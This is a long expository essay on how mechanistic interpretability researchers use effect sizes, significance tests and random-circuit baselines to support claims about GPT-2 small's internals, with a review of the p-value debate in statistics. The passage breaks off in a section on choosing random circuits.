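# Effect sizes or significance tests as evidence about the insides of neural networks

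## Claims about a network's internals and the numbers offered for them

Mechanistic interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure but not the resulting computation, which lies in millions or billions of numerical weights. Researchers therefore experiment on the trained network and make claims such as "this component copies the name" or "this subnetwork compares the two dates". They usually give a number with the claim, such as an accuracy, a share of some behaviour lost or restored, or occasionally a p-value. There is little agreement on what the number has to be to support the claim. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in statistics, finds no consensus on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. It suggests that statisticians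 develop a measure of the "variance explained" by a proposed mechanism, like the one used in regression.

### GPT-2 small and the indirect object task

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes the information at each position separately. Each layer adds the outputs of its heads and its feed-forward block to the vector that came in (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace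 the output of one head and let the rest of the network run as usual. The network's activations are the values of all these vectors and outputs for a given input. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Indirect object identification is a much-studied task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) analysed it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt, taken from *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024), is "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

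A logit difference is the natural logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, so a difference of 0 means the model favours neither name. Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.3% of the prompts, but gave it an average probability of only 49%, because other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, presumably under the stricter rule that the right name must be more probable than every other token. How well the model appears to do the task therefore depends on the score used.

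### Probes

A probe supports the claim that the activations at some point in the network contain a given piece of information. For example, the claim might be that, by the eighth layer, GPT-2 small's activations encode whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. A researcher runs the model on a few thousand prompts, saves the activations at the last token, labels each prompt "first" or "second", and trains a small classifier to predict the label from the activations alone. The researcher then reports the classifier's accuracy on prompts not used in training. If the property is a quantity, such as the distance in tokens between the name's two mentions, the researcher fits a regression instead and reports R squared, which is one minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the squared deviations from the mean. An R squared of 1 means perfect prediction, and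 0 means the probe does no better than always guessing the average.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe under that name, though Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, finds the same idea in two 2015 studies of word vectors. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. In the example of the repeated name, blind guessing gives a baseline of 50% if the two orders are equally common. The right baseline may well be higher, since several studies in Belinkov's review found that probes recover a good deal of information even from randomised networks.

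A high probe accuracy also does not show that the network uses the information. Researchers train the probe separately, after training the network, so it may pick up something that has no effect on the network's output. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept probe accuracy as evidence that a property is present, but not that it has a causal role. They also warn against concluding from a low accuracy that the property is absent.

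### Ablation and patching

To show that a component causes a behaviour, researchers have to interfere with the component. The simplest way is ablation, which replaces its output with an uninformative value. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros, known as zero ablation, gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the component's average output. They instead used mean ablation, which replaced each head's output with its average over prompts of the same form that contain three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went for a walk, Charlie gave an apple to"). This average preserves the information that a name belongs in this place but removes which name it is. The reported number is the fall in the logit difference, either in raw units or as a share of the intact model's score.

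A small drop in performance after ablation is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads, which attend to the indirect object and copy its name to the output. When they ablated all three together, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so.

Activation patching is more selective, because it replaces a component's activations with those from a second, chosen prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the researcher stores the activations. The corrupted run uses a prompt that changes the answer, for instance "When Mary and John went for a walk, Mary gave an apple to". The patched run uses the corrupted prompt again, but with the activation of one component restored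 from the clean run. Writing each run's logit difference by the name of the run, the normalised recovery is

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run −3.5 (the model now favours "John") and the patched run −1.4. The recovery is (−1.4 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 2.1 / 7 = 0.30. A value of 0 means the patch restored nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. The value can fall outside this range, and it becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs score nearly the same, because the denominator is then close to zero.

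A component's score also depends on the direction of the patch. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes denoising, which puts clean activations into a corrupted run, from noising, which puts corrupted activations into a clean run. Denoising tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. If a later head works only when heads A and B both supply the right signal, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone leaves it intact. The same head can therefore score zero in one direction and high in the other, with no error in either experiment.

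The choice of corrupted prompt also limits what patching can find, because patching detects only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If the prompts differ only in which name repeats, patching misses any component that merely establishes that a name should come next.

### Circuits

A circuit is a subnetwork claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. It is a subgraph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit for the indirect object task with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. In its main part, some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, and others use that signal to steer the name movers away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name.

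Such a claim usually comes with a faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit's behaviour matches that of the whole network on the task. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head at every token position where the circuit did not need it, and ran the prompts again. The mean logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They left all the feed-forward blocks in place, so the 87% reflects the circuit's heads and those blocks together. Other work, including that of Shi and colleagues, reports faithfulness as a distance between circuit and model, so lower is better.

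Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-measured the same circuit and found that the percentage depends heavily on the procedure. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, keeping to the token positions in the original claim, the median score was well over 100%. The order of averaging also mattered. Suppose the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit scores 3 and 2. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had averaged the scores first, and the other order gave substantially higher figures on the real circuit. A faithfulness score therefore means little without its estimand, the exact quantity the study tries to estimate, including the inputs and interventions that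 enter the average.

### The statistical terms

A recovery of 0.30 or a faithfulness of 87% is the result of one experiment. To say how well such a figure would hold up if the experiment were repeated, researchers need some statistical terms, which an invented example can illustrate. A researcher ablates one head on 100 prompts and records how far the logit difference falls on each. The mean fall is 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.80 across prompts. The standard error of the mean is 0.80 / √100 = 0.08.

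The null hypothesis is that ablating the head has an average effect of exactly zero, which makes it a nil null. The observed mean is 0.20 / 0.08 = 2.5 standard errors from zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis were true, and it is about 0.01. The researcher sets a threshold for the p-value beforehand, called the significance level, which is most often 0.05. Since 0.01 is below 0.05, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis. Statisticians call this procedure null hypothesis significance testing.

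A significance test makes a type I error when it rejects a true null hypothesis and a type II error when it fails to reject a false one. The significance level caps the type I error rate. Power is the probability of avoiding a type II error when an effect of a given size exists. If the true mean fall is 0.20, a test on 100 prompts detects it about 70% of the time, and a test on 200 prompts about 94%.

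The effect size is how large the difference is. In raw units it is 0.20 logits, which is about 6% of the model's usual 3.56. In standardised units it is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 standard deviations. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.04 to 0.36. Over repeated samples, 95% of intervals computed this way contain the true value. This interval is consistent with the head contributing anywhere from about 1% to 10% of the behaviour. The p-value alone does not determine the size of the effect. A mean fall of 0.02 over 10,000 prompts with the same spread would also lie 2.5 standard errors from zero and give nearly the same p-value, which is one reason people object to significance tests.

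Statisticians have never agreed on what to do with a p-value. Ronald Fisher, who made it popular in the 1920s, treated it as a graded measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, so 0.001 is stronger evidence than 0.04. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, writing around 1930, wanted a decision rule. The researcher states a null and an alternative hypothesis, fixes the significance level, picks the test with the most power, and then accepts or rejects the null. At a level of 0.05, p-values of 0.001 and 0.04 lead to the same decision, and the rule's guarantee applies to the rate of errors over many uses, not to any single case. Most scientists blend the two approaches. Shi and colleagues, for instance, write that a smaller p-value is stronger evidence, and then reject or retain each hypothesis at a fixed level.

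### Where chance comes in

These terms all depend on chance, and it is not obvious that a trained network involves any. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that a fixed input and a fixed intervention fully determine the activations and the output. If the claim in the example were only about those 100 prompts, the mean fall of 0.20 would be exact and there would be nothing to test. Chance is involved when a claim also covers runs that the researcher did not make.

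The most familiar source of uncertainty is the sampling of prompts. Wang and colleagues generated theirs from 15 sentence templates, filling in names, places and objects at random. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) therefore treats a component's importance as a random variable that changes from prompt to prompt. The average over a finite dataset estimates its expected value over all prompts of that kind. Running 100,000 prompts through a small model takes little compute and brings the sampling error in a mean close to zero, but the result still covers only sentences that the 15 templates can produce.

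Researchers often also sample the interventions, for example by randomly choosing the corrupted prompt or which internal variables to swap between two runs. Asiaee notes that swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests a milder claim than swapping with probability 0.5, so the meaning of the resulting number depends on the sampling rule.

The random sample in a significance test can also consist of circuits. To test a published circuit, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits from the same network, each built from random paths from input to output, and measured how often the published circuit was more faithful than a random one. The sample size in that test is the number of random circuits, regardless of how many prompts were used to score each one.

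Training is the remaining source of uncertainty. A second training run from different random starting weights (a different seed) produces a different network. A claim about GPT-2 small as released concerns one set of weights, but a claim about how transformers of this kind handle indirect objects has a sample of only one seed. Probes and other tools that need training add seeds of their own, and Barez and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis under several. Testing more prompts does not reduce this uncertainty, so even a very narrow interval computed across prompts does not measure how much the result would vary between training runs.

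Researchers have proposed four kinds of statistical evidence for claims that a component, direction in activation space or subnetwork carries out a given computation. Significance tests compare the result with what a stated null hypothesis predicts, for example that the circuit does no better than most random circuits. Effect sizes with a calibrated baseline report how far the result exceeds the score that the same method gives where the claimed mechanism is absent, as in a network with randomised weights. Equivalence tests take as their null hypothesis that an effect is large enough to matter, so rejecting it supports the claim that the effect is negligible. Bayesian model comparison weighs rival mechanisms using a Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another.

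## What statisticians object to in significance tests, and the defence

Scientists have argued over significance tests for almost as long as they have used them. The statistician Joseph Berkson attacked the tests in 1938, and the psychologist Jacob Cohen said his own criticisms were not new when he published *The Earth Is Round (p < .05)* in 1994. Most of the critics had psychology or medicine in mind, where observations are expensive, effects are small and theories rarely predict a number. Their objections apply to research on neural networks only to the extent that it shares those features.

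### A null hypothesis that nobody believes

Most significance tests in psychology use a nil null hypothesis, for example that two groups have exactly the same average. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that such a hypothesis is practically always false. For the averages to match exactly, every influence on the measurement would have to be equal in both groups, or the differences would have to cancel out. Meehl and his colleague David Lykken had data on more than 55,000 high school seniors in Minnesota, covering 45 assorted variables such as birth order, religious preference and interest in woodworking. They found a statistically significant relationship in 91% of the pairs of variables.

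Meehl then applied this to theories that predict only the direction of a difference. Even if such a theory is worthless, some difference exists, so the prediction is right half the time by luck. A small study often misses the difference, but as the sample grows, the worthless theory's chance of a significant success rises towards one half. Better data thus make the test easier to pass. In physics they make it harder, because the theory predicts a particular value, that value is the null hypothesis, and more precise measurement is more likely to reject it if the theory is false.

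In *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman admits that he had read Meehl's paper several times without noticing this contrast. He does not think psychologists can fix the problem by building theories like those in physics. He would rather they stop rejecting hypotheses that nobody believes, build the best models they can, and replace them as data accumulate.

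*The Earth is Flat* (2019) gives a reasonable answer to the complaint that a significant result is never news. It points out that researchers hardly ever conclude merely that a difference exists. They conclude that it is positive or negative, which they often do not know beforehand. For example, nobody could have deduced from first principles whether most people are left-handed or right-handed. This does not answer Meehl's argument, which was about directional predictions from the start.

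Cohen accepted that testing a null hypothesis of zero effect may be legitimate in randomised experiments, or where any departure from chance would matter, as in laboratory tests of clairvoyance. He also saw a use for tests whose null hypothesis covers a range of effects too small to matter. Serlin and Lapsley call this the good-enough principle in *Rationality in Psychological Research*, and equivalence tests use the same idea.

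### What a p-value does and does not measure

In 2016 the American Statistical Association took a position on a specific matter of statistical practice for the first time. Wasserstein and Lazar introduced its statement in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*. One of the statement's six principles is that a p-value does not measure the size or importance of an effect, since even a tiny effect will have a small p-value if the sample is large enough. Cohen gave the example of a highly significant correlation between height and intelligence in 14,000 schoolchildren. If the relationship were causal, raising a child's IQ from 100 to 130 with growth hormone would require making the child 14 feet taller.

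Defenders of the tests accept the arithmetic and recommend reporting the effect size and a confidence interval next to the p-value, which Cohen also wanted. The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo goes further and uses the test itself to work out how large an effect the data support. In her account of severe testing, data support a claim only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false, had it been false.

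The severity of a claim can be calculated. In the invented example of the previous section, ablating a head on 100 prompts lowered the logit difference by 0.20 on average, with a standard error of 0.08. Take the claim that the true fall is greater than some value m. Its severity is the probability of observing a fall smaller than 0.20 if the true fall were exactly m:

severity = Φ((0.20 − m) / 0.08),

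where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. The claim that the fall exceeds 0 has a severity of 0.99. For a fall above 0.10 the figure is 0.89, and for a fall above 0.20 it is 0.50. With the mean fall of 0.02 over 10,000 prompts, which had nearly the same p-value, the first claim again has a severity of 0.99, but the claim of a fall above 0.10 has a severity of practically zero. So the same p-value supports a smaller claim when the sample is larger. The numbers coincide with those of one-sided confidence intervals, and a critic may fairly ask what severity adds to the interval apart from its interpretation.

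A more common mistake is to read a p-value of 0.01 as a 1% chance that the null hypothesis is true. The p-value is a probability of data given a hypothesis. Finding the probability of the hypothesis given the data also requires knowing how probable the hypothesis was beforehand. Cohen illustrates this with a screening test for schizophrenia, which he takes to affect 2% of adults. The test detects 95% of cases and wrongly flags 3% of healthy people. Among 1,000 adults, it flags about 19 of the 20 who have the condition and about 29 of the 980 who do not. About 60% of those who test positive are therefore healthy, even though a healthy person has only a 3% chance of testing positive.

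Even people who teach statistics misinterpret significance tests. In *Abandon Statistical Significance*, McShane, Gal and colleagues (2017) describe a study in which psychology students and staff judged whether six statements about a result with p = 0.01 were true. All six were false, but none of the 44 students and only 6 of the 30 professors and lecturers who taught statistics recognised this.

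Defenders of significance tests usually blame readers for misinterpreting them. A test limits how often a procedure goes wrong, and was never meant to give the probability of a hypothesis. Anyone who wants that probability has to supply a prior, and Cohen concedes that researchers do not normally have one. This defence seems right, but even people who teach the tests regularly misread them, which is a practical problem that correct definitions have not fixed.

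### Thresholds and published results

A significance threshold turns graded evidence into a yes or a no. Suppose a researcher ablates two heads, each on its own set of 100 prompts. The logit difference falls by 0.20 for the first head and 0.10 for the second, each with a standard error of 0.08, so the p-values are 0.01 and 0.21. The gap between the heads is 0.10, with a standard error of 0.11 and a p-value of about 0.38, so the data do not show that the heads differ. A threshold of 0.05 could still lead the researcher to report that the first head matters and the second does not.

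McShane and colleagues think this sort of reasoning results naturally from sorting evidence into categories. They would treat the p-value as continuous but give it no special weight. Its calculation assumes that the statistical model is correct and the measurements have no systematic error, so a small p-value may only mean that one of these assumptions is false.

Mayo answers that testing a claim requires stating in advance which results would not count in its favour. Without any threshold, a researcher can interpret almost any outcome as support. The psychologist Daniël Lakens defends thresholds on grounds closer to Neyman and Pearson's. He argues that scientists have to decide which claims to act on, and that a threshold fixed beforehand limits how often they act wrongly. He and his colleagues have argued that researchers should choose and justify a threshold for each study rather than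 always using 0.05.

Another common mistake is to read a non-significant result as showing that there is no effect. In the invented example, the test on 100 prompts would miss a true fall of 0.20 in about three studies out of ten. Few dispute this point. *Throwing out the Hypothesis-Testing Baby with the Statistically-Significant Bathwater*, a defence of hypothesis testing, accepts the critics' complaint that researchers constantly make this error. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers can use an equivalence test instead.

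The last objection is that when journals or authors select results for significance, the selected estimates can mislead in two ways. Gelman and Carlin (2014) call an estimate with the wrong sign a Type S error and an exaggerated magnitude a Type M error. Suppose the true fall in the logit difference is only 0.05 and the standard error is still 0.08. To be significant at the 0.05 level, an estimate must be at least 0.157 from zero, more than three times the true value. About 10% of studies would produce a significant result. Those estimates would average nearly four times the true value in magnitude, and about one in twenty would have the wrong sign.

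Gelman and Carlin recommended that other researchers do such calculations both before and after a study. Yet Gelman (2016), in *More on my paper with John Carlin*, wrote that he would not typically use them himself, because he does not want to summarise results by significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising because the original paper had recommended them so forcefully. The arithmetic holds either way, but the exaggeration comes from selecting results, and selecting them by a large Bayes factor or a large estimated effect would exaggerate them too. Journals can avoid much of the problem by accepting a study on its design before anyone knows the results, whatever statistic the study then reports.

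### From the 2016 statement to 2026

The association's statement warned against basing conclusions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, but did not recommend abandoning thresholds. Over the next three years, two groups of reformers called for more definite changes, but disagreed about what those should be.

Daniel Benjamin and 71 coauthors proposed in 2017 to keep a significance threshold but lower it from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new effects. They calculated that a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly 14 to 26 in favour of an effect. They also cited large replication projects. *Let's Set Half a Percent as the Standard for Statistical Significance* reports their figures for psychology, where 50% of the original findings with p below 0.005 replicated, against 24% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. In experimental economics the rates were 85% and 44%. Keeping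 80% power at the stricter threshold would require samples about 70% larger.

McShane and colleagues objected that the proposal does not define a "new" effect. They also showed that it gives odd results when two studies of the same phenomenon reach p-values such as 0.003 and 0.03. If the study with 0.003 comes first, the other counts as a successful replication because the old threshold applies to it, but if the order is reversed, the replication fails. They were unsure whether a stricter threshold would improve the literature or make it worse, since the effects that passed would be even more exaggerated. Mayo argued in *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) that the case for 0.005 redefines power in terms of Bayes factors, and so assumes the Bayesian standard of evidence that it needs to defend.

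McShane and colleagues wanted to drop significance thresholds as the default without banning p-values. Editors and researchers would consider the p-value together with earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism, the quality of the design and data, and the costs and benefits of acting on the result.

In March 2019 that view gained much public support. *The American Statistician*, one of the association's journals, published 43 papers on life after p < 0.05. Its editors, including Wasserstein and Lazar, concluded that it was "time to stop using the term 'statistically significant' entirely", according to Times Higher Education's *End use of ‘statistical significance’ in results, scholars urge*. In the same week Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane called in *Nature* for an end to statistical significance. More than 800 scientists and statisticians signed their call,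 according to The Scientist. The invitation to sign, which Gelman's blog printed as *Abandon / Retire Statistical Significance* (2019), gives the main target as "proofs of the null", meaning claims of no effect based on non-significant results.

Some readers took the journal's editorial for official policy, so Karen Kafadar, president of the American Statistical Association (ASA), set up a task force to prevent the confusion. Its 2021 report, *ASA President's Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability*, describes p-values and significance tests as "important tools that should not be abandoned", if people apply and interpret them properly. The task force found thresholds helpful "when actions are required", and advised setting them based on the study's goals and the consequences of a wrong decision. In *Statisticians Rise Up To Defend (error statistical) Hypothesis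 Testing* (2021), Mayo welcomed the report but complained that its publication had been blocked for nearly a year.

Critics and defenders of significance tests both want effect sizes and uncertainty in every report, and neither group accepts a p-value as sufficient on its own. They still disagree about whether a fixed significance threshold should be part of ordinary scientific reporting.

Scientists' habits have hardly changed in the meantime. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) reviews ten years of reform and cites an analysis of biomedical papers that report p-values. Since 1998, between 94% and 98% of them have contained at least one p-value of 0.05 or less. How journals accept papers seems to matter more than the official guidance. In psychology, 96% of standard articles confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of articles that journals had accepted before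 the results were known.

Patra and Jha take neither side. They hold that each method's guarantee, such as a 5% rate of false alarms, is valid only if the researchers collected and analysed the data as the method assumes. One of their simulations, in which there was no effect, checked the p-value up to 100 times as data came in and stopped at the first value below 0.05. The false alarm rate was 37.6% instead of 5%.

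### Which objections apply to networks

Meehl's point about the nil null also applies to transformers, except that some effects there are exactly zero because of the architecture. In the last layer, for example, a head's output at an early token position cannot reach the prediction at the final position, so ablating it there does not change that prediction on any prompt. A researcher can know this without running a test. Most other components add their output to vectors that later layers take as input, and their average effect would be exactly zero only if all the resulting changes cancelled out.

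With enough prompts, then, nearly every such component will have a significant effect. If d is the mean effect in standard deviations and n is the number of independent prompts, the number of standard errors between the mean and zero is

z = d × √n.

A standardised effect of 0.02 gives these results:

| Prompts | z | p-value (two-sided) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | about 5 × 10⁻⁸⁹ |

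Every row has the same effect, a fall of 0.016 logits if the standard deviation is 0.80 logits, as in the invented example. That is less than half a percent of GPT-2 small's usual score on the indirect object task. A psychologist would need nearly 10,000 participants for an effect this small to be significant, but Wang and colleagues scored GPT-2 small on 100,000 prompts. The objection about large samples is therefore stronger for networks than for psychology.

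It also weakens the evidence for claims such as "this head contributes to the behaviour", which predict only that ablation will lower the logit difference. With enough prompts, a researcher who picked heads at random and guessed the direction of each effect by coin toss would get a significant confirmation about half the time. Claims about whole circuits can be more like the physics predictions Meehl described. If a circuit accounts for the entire behaviour, it should score the same as the full model, and using more prompts makes that a harder test to pass. Very few circuits would match exactly. Wang and colleagues' circuit fell short by 0.46 logits, and the useful question is whether a shortfall of that size is acceptable.

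The problems of small samples, on the other hand, mostly go away when prompts are easy to generate. A psychologist with 100 participants can fairly blame a non-significant result on a lack of data, but someone studying a small language model can usually run more prompts. More prompts also reduce exaggeration. With 10,000 prompts instead of 100, the true fall of 0.05 in the earlier example would be more than six standard errors from zero. The test would detect it practically every time, and the significant estimates would be about the right size.

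All this assumes that the prompts are independent, and prompts from a few templates may not be. If m prompts share each template, and the effects on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of prompts is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

If 100,000 prompts come from 15 templates and ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is about 300, and an effect of 0.02 standard deviations gives a z of about 0.35 instead of 6.3. Adding more prompts from the same templates would barely increase the effective sample size. The sample size is the full 100,000 only for a claim about those 15 templates.

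Some advice to interpretability researchers conflicts with the large-sample objection. It holds that data are usually easy to collect, so anyone with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.05 should collect more until p is below 0.001. The supporting evidence comes from psychology, where 74% of studies replicated if their main effects had p-values of 0.005 or less, compared with 28% if the p-values were between 0.005 and 0.05. There is also a statistical reason to distrust borderline values. If a study has 80% power, nearly three quarters of its significant results should have p-values below 0.01, so a paper in which most are between 0.01 and 0.05 probably involves low power or selective reporting.

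The advice is sound for ruling out sampling error, but the replication figures do not transfer easily to neural networks. Psychologists rarely have enormous samples, so a very small p-value in their field often indicates a substantial effect, whereas in a network study it may indicate only that someone ran many prompts. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations reaches p < 0.001 at about 27,000 independent prompts, but the larger sample does not make the effect more important. Collecting data until p passes a threshold is also the kind of repeated checking that Patra and Jha simulated. The stricter threshold reduces this problem, but a researcher can avoid it entirely by fixing the number of new prompts in advance and testing only those.

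Training runs are far more expensive than prompts, so claims about them again face the problems of small samples. Suppose a researcher trains five networks from different seeds, measures the average effect of the same kind of component in each, and wants to generalise to other networks trained this way. The sample size is five, however many prompts each network processed. For the mean to be significant at 0.05 in an ordinary t-test, it must be at least 1.24 standard deviations from zero, where the standard deviation is the spread between networks. Such a study can easily miss a real effect, and if researchers publish only significant results, the published effects will be too large.

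## The case for significance tests: comparing a circuit with random circuits

A faithfulness score alone does not show whether a circuit is any good. Shi and colleagues make this point about the indirect object circuit, for which they quote a score of 0.2. The score is a distance from the full model, and whether 0.2 is close depends on how other subnetworks of the same model would score. If nearly all of them were ten times further away, 0.2 would be impressive. If half of them came within 0.2, the score would give no reason to think that anyone had found the right heads. (The figure itself is uncertain. The 2022 text by Wang and colleagues gives a gap of 0.46 logits. The abstract of their 2023 conference version counts 28 heads instead of 26, so the 0.2 may come from another version.)

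A significance test can supply the missing reference point, because the researcher has to state beforehand what an unremarkable result would look like. Shi and colleagues built five tests on this idea and applied them to six published circuits. This is the fullest use of significance tests on circuits so far, and later work starts from it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), for example, uses networks with randomised weights as its reference instead of random circuits.

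### Six circuits and five tests

Two of the six circuits are known to be correct, because a compiler called Tracr produced the transformers from short programs. One program reverses a sequence, and the other works out what share of the tokens so far are the letter x. Researchers found the other four circuits in trained transformers:

- Indirect object identification, in GPT-2 small, scored by the logit difference.
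- Greater-than, also in GPT-2 small. The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" should continue with a number above 73. The score is the probability of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.
- Induction, in a two-layer transformer. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the model should repeat "ley". The score is the log probability of the right token.
- Docstring, in a four-layer transformer. The model fills in the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The score is the logit of the right name minus the highest logit among the wrong ones.

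To run a circuit on its own, Shi and colleagues keep its edges and replace the values passed along all the other edges with zeros or with values from a corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the squared difference between the circuit's score and the model's, averaged over the prompts. To knock a circuit out, they replace only the values passed along the circuit's edges. Below, "the remainder" means the part of the model that still runs normally after a knockout.

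| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | What rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs | Distance of the observed share from one half | Circuit and model perform differently |
| Independence | The remainder's scores are independent of the model's | A measure of dependence between the two sets of scores | The remainder still carries information about the task |
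| Minimality | Removing a given edge changes the circuit's score more than removing 90% of irrelevant edges would | Share of irrelevant edges that matter less | The edge is unnecessary |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than less than 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits that are less faithful | The circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits |
| Partial necessity | Knocking out the circuit does more damage than knocking out at most 90% of random circuits | Share of random circuits whose removal does less damage | Removing the circuit is unusually harmful |

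In the tests for equivalence, independence and minimality, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the test doesn't reject it. In the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is unremarkable, so a circuit passes only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

Shi and colleagues set the significance level at 0.05 and the quantile at 0.9 throughout. They drew 100 random circuits for the sufficiency and partial necessity tests. For the minimality test, they drew 10,000 random edges for the two tasks in GPT-2 small and 1,000 for the other tasks.

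### How many random circuits a circuit has to beat

The sufficiency test is the simplest of the five. The researcher draws n random circuits, measures how faithful each one is, and counts the number w that are less faithful than the published circuit. If the published circuit beat exactly 90% of all random circuits, w would follow a binomial distribution, so the p-value is

p = Σ C(n, k) × 0.9^k × 0.1^(n − k), summed from k = w to k = n,

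where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k circuits out of n.

With 100 random circuits, 95 wins give a p-value of 0.058 and 96 wins give 0.024, so the circuit needs 96 wins to be significant at the 0.05 level. With 10,000 random circuits, it needs only about 9,050.

| Random circuits drawn | Wins needed | Win rate needed | 95% confidence interval for the true win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 0.960 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
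| 10,000 | 9,050 | 0.905 | 0.90 to 0.91 |

The win rate is itself an effect size, which statisticians call the probability of superiority. A value of 0.5 means the circuit is no better than a typical random one, and 1 means it beats them all. The p-value adds only the uncertainty that comes from the number of random circuits drawn. Researchers can quickly remove that uncertainty by drawing more. Shi and colleagues' software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on one graphics card, so 10,000 would take hours at most. With that many draws, the win rate is known to within a percentage point, and a test adds little.

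With only 100 random circuits for comparison, the test can also miss good circuits. A circuit that truly beats 95% of random circuits has a 44% chance of passing, which requires at least 96 wins. Reporting only the failure would hide a win rate that most readers would find respectable.

Comparing ranks has an advantage over comparing raw faithfulness scores. The scores for the four tasks are in different units (logits, probabilities and log probabilities), so 0.2 in one unit cannot be compared with 0.05 in another. A win rate means the same thing for every task, and the binomial calculation assumes no particular distribution of scores.

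However, a circuit's rank among random circuits does not show how well it performs. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), whose experimental configuration Shi and colleagues reused, measured the published circuits directly in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The indirect object circuit had a mean logit difference of 3.24 against the model's 4.11, and the greater-than circuit had a probability difference of 72% against 84%. The docstring circuit, with 37 edges, had a mean logit difference of −1.6 against the model's 0.48, so on average it gave a wrong argument name a higher logit than the right one. Yet Shi and colleagues found this circuit significantly more faithful than random circuits, even when the random circuits were far larger. Both results can be true because most random circuits may do even worse.

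The p-value also treats the prompts as fixed. Conmy and colleagues used 50 prompts for the indirect object task, all from one template in which two people go to a store and one hands over a bottle of milk. If Shi and colleagues kept that sample, their result concerns one sentence with different names, no matter how many random circuits they drew.

There is evidence that results depend on which sentences are tested. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found that the indirect object circuit fails to reproduce the model's behaviour on a sizeable share of inputs, and speculates that sentences about romantic objects are especially prone to this. If such sentences are rare, they will barely affect the average. Miller and colleagues found that the same circuit's faithfulness depends on the order of the two names and on how many prompts go into the mean ablation. They needed only about four prompts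 to reproduce the published 87%, and larger samples gave higher figures. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests hold the experimental setup fixed, and warn that conclusions can differ considerably between setups.

### Which random circuits to draw

How often a circuit beats random circuits depends on which random circuits it is compared with. Shi and colleagues built each random circuit by adding random paths until it had at least a chosen number of edges. They could make the test easier or harder by changing that number.

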